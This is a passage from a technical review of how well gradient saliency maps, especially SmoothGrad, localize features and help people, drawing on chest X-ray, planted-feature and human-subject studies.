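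*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. One dataset has outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and the other has boxes around signs of pneumonia. The table shows the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area gets a higher value than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

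| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.624 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.669 | 0.787 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.640 | 0.608 |
| Average of the training and validation marks | 0.730 | 0.886 |

For pneumonia, averaging lowers the vanilla gradient's localization score by 0.16 and that of Integrated Gradients by 0.18. For pneumothorax, it leaves the vanilla gradient's score unchanged and lowers that of Integrated Gradients by 0.03. Arun and colleagues describe their SmoothGrad as also applying Gaussian smoothing to the resulting maps, so averaging over noisy copies may not be the only cause of the drops.

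The last row is a baseline that uses, for every patient, the same picture of where the disease usually appears. It beats all four maps on both diseases, so a map can score well on localization even if it contains no information about the network or the X-ray. The pointing game has a similar weakness on photographs, where Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre does well.

Arun and colleagues also compared each trained network with one with random weights, this time using the area under the precision-recall curve. The vanilla gradient located both diseases better with the trained network than with the random one. SmoothGrad located pneumothorax no better with the trained network, and it located pneumonia better with the random one. The same was true when SmoothGrad was applied to Integrated Gradients.

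### When the network looks elsewhere

A network may rely on something other than the outlined object, as the classifier that relied on snow did. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that label an empty green landscape as a herd of sheep.

Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a network in their X-ray study could learn to detect a pneumothorax by looking for the chest tube used to treat it. Much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area, so a faithful map of such a network would score lower for highlighting it.

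This objection weakens the evidence against SmoothGrad as well as the evidence for it. If averaging lowered the scores on OpenImages, it may have done so by revealing that the network really relied on the surroundings. The comparison with random weights is harder to explain this way. Both methods used the same trained network, and its vanilla gradient located pneumonia better than a random network's did. Averaging lost that advantage, whatever the network was using.

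One remedy is to combine photographs into a grid. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) do this in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, which extends their earlier study. They put four confidently classified photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, compute the map for one class, and measure the share of its positive importance that falls in that class's cell. Each object's surroundings now count as part of its cell. A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

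Maps that use input gradients did poorly on this test, with positive importance nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Blurring mostly beat SmoothGrad here, even though Rao and colleagues had chosen SmoothGrad's best noise level between 1% and 30%. But the whole grid still feeds into each class score. In one grid with two dog breeds, features of one dog affected the score for the other, so a map that highlighted both may have been correct.

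Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version in which each cell has its own classifier, with no connections to the other cells. The other cells can't affect that classifier's score, so any importance they receive is an error. The gradient methods get nearly perfect results because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero.

The gradient at such a pixel is also zero on every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad all give the pixel exactly zero. The correct answer is certain here, but the test is too easy to show whether averaging helps.

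### Making the network use a planted feature

It is harder to guarantee that a network does use a region. Adding a watermark to every picture of one class isn't enough, because the network could ignore the watermark and still recognise the object. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by corrupting the original labels.

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and reassign each label at random, so that the bird no longer says anything about the label.
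2. Change the images that now have the positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. Leave the others alone.
3. Train a network and test it on new images treated in the same way.
4. If it gets far more than half of them right, it must be using the planted change. Measure what share of the map's total absolute importance falls in the changed region.

The region has to include every place where a change could occur. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class by the missing watermark at the top, so a saliency map can be correct to mark the top as important even though there is no watermark there. Zhou, Booth and colleagues say that earlier tests with planted ground truth often overlooked this.

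They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them reached more than 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all the importance should fall in the changed region. None of the five methods they tested, including the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, consistently placed it there. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes when combined with different sets of other parts. When the changed region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put 69% of the importance there, compared with 40% for an even spread.

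This is a strong answer to the background objection, because a network can't reach 95% accuracy on random labels by using the bird. But the derivatives elsewhere needn't be zero. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the gradient was nonzero on a patch of random pixels that was useless for the task. High accuracy limits how often irrelevant pixels change the prediction, but the score can still vary slightly with them.

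Small values over a large area also add up. Suppose a watermark covers 2% of an image and has a value of 10 at each pixel, while the speckle elsewhere has a typical magnitude of 1. The watermark stands out clearly in the map but gets only 17% of the total importance. If averaging 25 noisy copies shrinks the speckle to 0.2 and leaves the watermark unchanged, its share rises to 51%. The watermark's pixels rank highest in both maps, so a higher share needn't mean that averaging revealed anything new.

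*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compares the importance a method gives the same region in two networks, so it doesn't need to know the correct amount for either. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, then trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good method should therefore give the object's pixels more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

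In a finer version, a dog appears in some scene classes and not in others, and should matter more the fewer classes it appears in. Zhou, Booth and colleagues object that the network could still ignore the dog and rely on the scenery. Yang and Kim checked for this by removing the dog. When the dog had appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%, so the network was using the dog, though evidently not in every image. Their tests included the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, and the ranking of methods changed with the measure.

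Artificial data can let the experimenter know the size of each feature's effect as well as its location. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution (2024)* describes a regression task in which three features have linear effects and a fourth has a quadratic one. SmoothGrad's values were visibly less scattered than the vanilla gradient's, but both methods gave the linear features a value close to 1 regardless of how much they contributed to a particular prediction.

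A gradient saliency map shows each feature's derivative, which can differ from the feature's contribution to the output. A feature with the effect $x$ adds 0.1 to the output at $x = 0.1$ and 3 at $x = 3$, but its derivative is 1 at both. A feature with the effect $x^2$ adds 1 at $x = -1$, but its derivative there is −2, so the map gets the sign wrong. Averaging over zero-mean noise can't correct this, because the average of $2(x + \epsilon)$ is still $2x$.

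## What people see in smoothed maps and what they can do with them

Saliency maps are made for people to look at, but most of the tests described so far don't involve people. Some researchers have asked viewers whether a map looks clear or convincing. Others have measured how well people use maps for a task, such as predicting the network's next answer or spotting a faulty network. People may like a map that doesn't help them with such tasks.

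### Ratings of clarity and trust

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate vanilla gradient maps. The students saw 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with maps from three versions of the network. The first version had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input, and the third had adversarial training plus a blurring step after an early layer.

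The students didn't know which map came from which version. They rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision (sufficiency) and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| ROAD score, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
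| ROAD score, Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Network's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the last one the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial network's map and 15% chose the ordinary network's. They often called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy".

This smoothing happens inside the network, during training and afterwards, and each map is a single gradient, whereas SmoothGrad averages many gradients. The three maps also explain three different networks, so a cleaner map may be an accurate picture of a network with cleaner gradients. SmoothGrad changes the map without changing the network. The study is therefore evidence that people prefer clear maps in general, but it can't show whether noise averaging makes a map more informative.

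Between the last two versions, the sufficiency rating rose by 0.34 and the CIFAR-10 ROAD score by 0.01. The two scales are not comparable, so these figures don't show that the maps gained more in appeal than in faithfulness. The last step accounts for about a quarter of the total rise on each scale. The ratings also combine the two image collections, and on Fashion MNIST the ROAD score fell before it rose.

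The trust ratings are harder to defend. The adversarial network was rated more than a point higher than the ordinary one, although it makes about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images. It withstands attacks far better, but nobody could see that from the maps.

Few studies have collected ratings of SmoothGrad against its base method. Smilkov and colleagues relied on their own inspection of 200 images. The closest evidence from other raters is a by-product of an experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). About 40% of participants who saw SmoothGrad maps of a properly working dog-breed classifier said the maps highlighted what they expected, compared with 30% for the vanilla gradient. The study had 54 participants, so the difference is about five people at most.

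There is even less evidence on the other two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. *NormLime* (2019) describes a study that showed crowd workers pictures from both, but each picture was an average over ten images of a class. We therefore can't use the ratings to judge whether either variant makes the explanation of a single prediction clearer.

### Predicting the network's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured understanding by whether people could predict a network's answers on new images. The study recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

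1. Study five images, each with the network's answer and, in most groups, a saliency map.
2. Predict the network's answers on seven new images, without maps.
3. Repeat both steps twice with new images.

Hiding the maps during the test matters because a visible map could give away the answer without explaining anything. One group never saw maps. To check whether seeing any heatmap makes people try harder, another group saw maps that mark eye-catching parts of the picture without using the network. Each group had about 30 people after screening.

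In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished wolves from huskies by relying on the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confuses. For the wolves and the foxes, half of the network's answers were wrong, so someone who always named the right animal would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tasks.

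| Map shown while learning | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Vanilla gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Compared with the vanilla gradient, averaging raises people's accuracy by about 8 points on wolves and huskies, makes no difference on leaves and lowers accuracy by about 4 points on foxes. Colin and colleagues report a utility score, which divides each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps. SmoothGrad scores 1.20 on wolves and huskies, 1.13 on leaves and 0.93 on foxes, while the vanilla gradient scores 1.06, 1.13 and 1.00.

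On wolves and huskies, SmoothGrad was significantly better than no map and the vanilla gradient was not, but this doesn't show that SmoothGrad was significantly better than the vanilla gradient. Integrated Gradients beat the group without maps by 9.5 points and still fell short of significance, so the 8.4-point gap between SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient would presumably have fallen short too. The test was strict because it corrected for comparisons between all pairs of groups, and a comparison planned in advance between just these two methods might have found a significant difference. On the foxes, no method differed significantly from having no map.

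Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the six methods they tested because it was the only one whose users did significantly better than the group without maps on both the wolf and leaf tasks. But Grad-CAM did slightly better on average across the three tasks.

They suggest that averaging helps when a network relies on something large. Speckle breaks up a patch of snow into dots, and a viewer can't tell whether the network uses the whole patch or some pattern among the dots. The leaf network relied on veins and edges, which a single gradient already shows well. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on two tasks that differ in many other ways. Arras and colleagues found the reverse in localization scores, where averaging helped with small objects and hardly at all with large ones. Both results could be right, because a person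 may struggle to see a large patch in a speckled map even when most of the map's importance lies inside it.

People given the clearer SmoothGrad maps also took longer on all three tasks than people given vanilla gradient maps, by 8 seconds on wolves and huskies, 56 on leaves and 42 on foxes.

The fox example may show a limit that smoothing can't remove. A saliency map shows which regions of an image the network uses, but not which features in those regions matter. If the maps for a kit fox and a red fox both highlight the ears, the viewer still doesn't know what about the ears matters. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* similarly objects that pixel attributions don't let people ask whether an abstract concept mattered.

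A smaller experiment gives an idea of how large an effect to expect. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people correctly predicted a network's answers 60.7% of the time with saliency maps and 55.1% without them. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, not SmoothGrad. The 5.6-point difference was barely statistically significant, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points.

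If replacing one map with a cleaner one helped people half as much as having a map at all, a study with that much variation would need about 240 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Colin and colleagues had about 30 per group, so their tie on leaves doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm from averaging.

### Spotting a faulty network

The 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues is the most direct comparison of SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient on a practical decision. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each classifier, they saw images with the network's labels and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale.

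One classifier was sound. Another had learned to recognise each dog breed by its background, because all the training images of a breed shared one, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The sound classifier's average rating was 3.88 with vanilla gradient maps and 3.77 with SmoothGrad (p = 0.815). For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, where a lower rating is better, the averages were 2.35 and 1.98 (p = 0.137). Neither difference was significant.

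On average, people rated the sound classifier 1.53 points higher than the faulty one with the vanilla gradient and 1.79 points higher with SmoothGrad, which is only weak evidence in favour of averaging. Integrated Gradients did clearly worse than both. With it, people rated the faulty classifier slightly higher, at 3.05 on average compared with 2.81 for the sound one.

The choice of map mattered less for the other faults. One classifier was trained on scrambled labels, one had a top layer of random weights, and one was tested on breeds absent from its training data. Participants rejected these classifiers mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely cited the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that this might change in a task where people can't check the labels themselves.

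That experiment had no group without maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included one in a similar task with 200 participants, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They warned one group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
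|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People with SmoothGrad maps rated the sound classifier above the faulty one whether or not they were warned. People without explanations did not, and those of them who were warned preferred the faulty one. So the maps seem to have helped a little. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so a tester who gives it has not rejected the product. The median fell to 2 only in the group that was warned and used TCAV, which scores how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen.

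This study had no group with vanilla gradient maps, so it can't show whether averaging deserves the credit.

Adebayo and colleagues also found a reason people might hesitate. They trained one set of networks to rely on a small text tag in the image and another set that ignored the tag. They then used structural similarity to compare the maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Each cell in the table gives the similarity first for networks that rely on the tag, then for those that ignore it.

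| Images | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.49, 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.73 |

A useful map would score high in the first case and low in the second. With SmoothGrad, the two scores are nearly equal for knees and dogs, so someone who sees the tag highlighted can't safely conclude that the network relies on it. Averaging widened the gap in the right direction for hands and dogs but almost eliminated it for knees. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, both methods matched the ideal map poorly, scoring 0.30 or less even for networks that relied on the cue.

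*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, reported an earlier and even less encouraging experiment. The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. A picture of a cab might carry the word "cab" or a random word. To find out what each network relied on, the researchers measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. Fifty crowd workers then looked at SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

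Workers got the right answer from the maps only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the right answer, the other did not. The experiment had no vanilla gradient maps, so the problem may apply to saliency maps in general. The experiment was also used to promote a rival method, which the workers didn't try on the same task.

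### Do automatic scores predict human results?

Colin and colleagues found that none of three faithfulness scores predicted well how useful a method was to people, so researchers cannot rely on these scores in place of expensive human studies. The scores, computed on a fixed network, were deletion, insertion and a version of the correlation test that Bykov and colleagues used. For deletion, the relation to usefulness was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful to people.

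This result is weaker than it sounds, because each task compared only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to reach the usual standard of significance. The fox task adds little evidence, since no map helped anyone with it. Deletion may also underrate coarse maps such as Grad-CAM, which helped people most with wolves and huskies. But insertion seems to favour coarse maps, and Colin and colleagues found that it was no better a guide.

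Simplicity did better on the wolf and husky task, where the simplest maps were the most useful, but the results on leaves were inconclusive. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from the size of its compressed image file.

*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) compared human and automatic rankings on a larger scale, using a guessing game with about 3,200 crowd workers. Each worker first saw only the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest and tried to pick the animal or dish from a list. After a wrong answer or an "I don't know", more pixels appeared. A map did well if workers recognised the object early.

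The crowd ranked Grad-CAM first. SmoothGrad and the vanilla gradient were close, and their order changed between the animal and food photographs, so averaging had no consistent advantage. None of the four automatic tests produced the same ranking as the crowd, though there was some agreement.

The automatic tests included one called ROAR, but Lu and colleagues describe a version that trains on altered images and tests on intact ones. Hooker and colleagues altered both, so the mismatch with the crowd doesn't apply directly to their test. The game also measures something other than faithfulness. If a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, a faithful map reveals patches of blue, and nobody can name the object from those. Lu and colleagues use the aeroplane example to explain why machines and people may need different pixels. This is a good reason for the two rankings to differ, but it also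 means the crowd's ranking shouldn't be treated as the correct answer for a test of faithfulness.

Some researchers still use automatic scores to choose methods for people to use. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), Integrated Gradients with squared noise averaging beat plain Integrated Gradients on the paper's own faithfulness tests on a network with a planted false cue. The paper concludes that the averaged version is the most promising for helping users find the cue. That may well be true, but given the results of Colin and colleagues, it needs to be tested with users.

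### Trust that a clean map hasn't earned

Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, compared SmoothGrad with LIME and SHAP and concluded that relying on such methods may be worse than not using them at all. A clean map could make this problem worse, because it lacks the speckle that viewers can take as a sign of uncertainty, and a tidy highlight on a dog's face looks conclusive.

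Some evidence supports this worry. The crowd workers who judged pictures and captions were as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers. The students who rated maps in 2026 put more trust in the classifications of networks that make more errors on ordinary images. The evidence is weak for a stronger claim by Colin and colleagues, that a wrong explanation is worse than none. People who saw unrelated maps did worse than people who saw no maps on two tasks, but only by 3 and 4 points, well below what the test could detect, and they did slightly better on the leaves task.

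The two experiments with dog classifiers are evidence against the idea that clean maps win trust regardless of what they highlight. In the 2020 experiment, people with SmoothGrad maps were no more inclined to sell the faulty classifier than people with vanilla gradient maps. In the 2022 experiment, they were less inclined to sell it than people without explanations. If clean maps won trust regardless of content, the faulty classifier's ratings should have gone up.

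In the 2020 experiment, however, the maps highlighted the background, so a careful viewer could see the fault. The dangerous case is a clean map that highlights the wrong thing. To test whether smoothing itself creates false confidence, an experimenter would show people the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad for the same network, include cases where the maps are known to mislead, and record both confidence and accuracy. None of these studies did that, so the claim is still a conjecture.

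One argument for smoothing is that people can't use a map that is too noisy to read. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a list of all the network's weights, which would be a perfectly faithful explanation that no one could use. Their wolf and husky task partly supports this argument, since the vanilla gradient helped people only a little and SmoothGrad helped more. On leaves, however, people read the unsmoothed map just as well as the smoothed one. And where speckle was a problem, Grad-CAM beat SmoothGrad by more than 8 points, so noise averaging isn't the only way to get a readable map.

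The reply is a good argument for showing people a smoothed map, but not for trusting what it appears to show. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible false cue to compute maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class it is supposed to signal. Their results suggest also comparing those maps with maps from a network known not to use the cue, because the tag often stood out in both.
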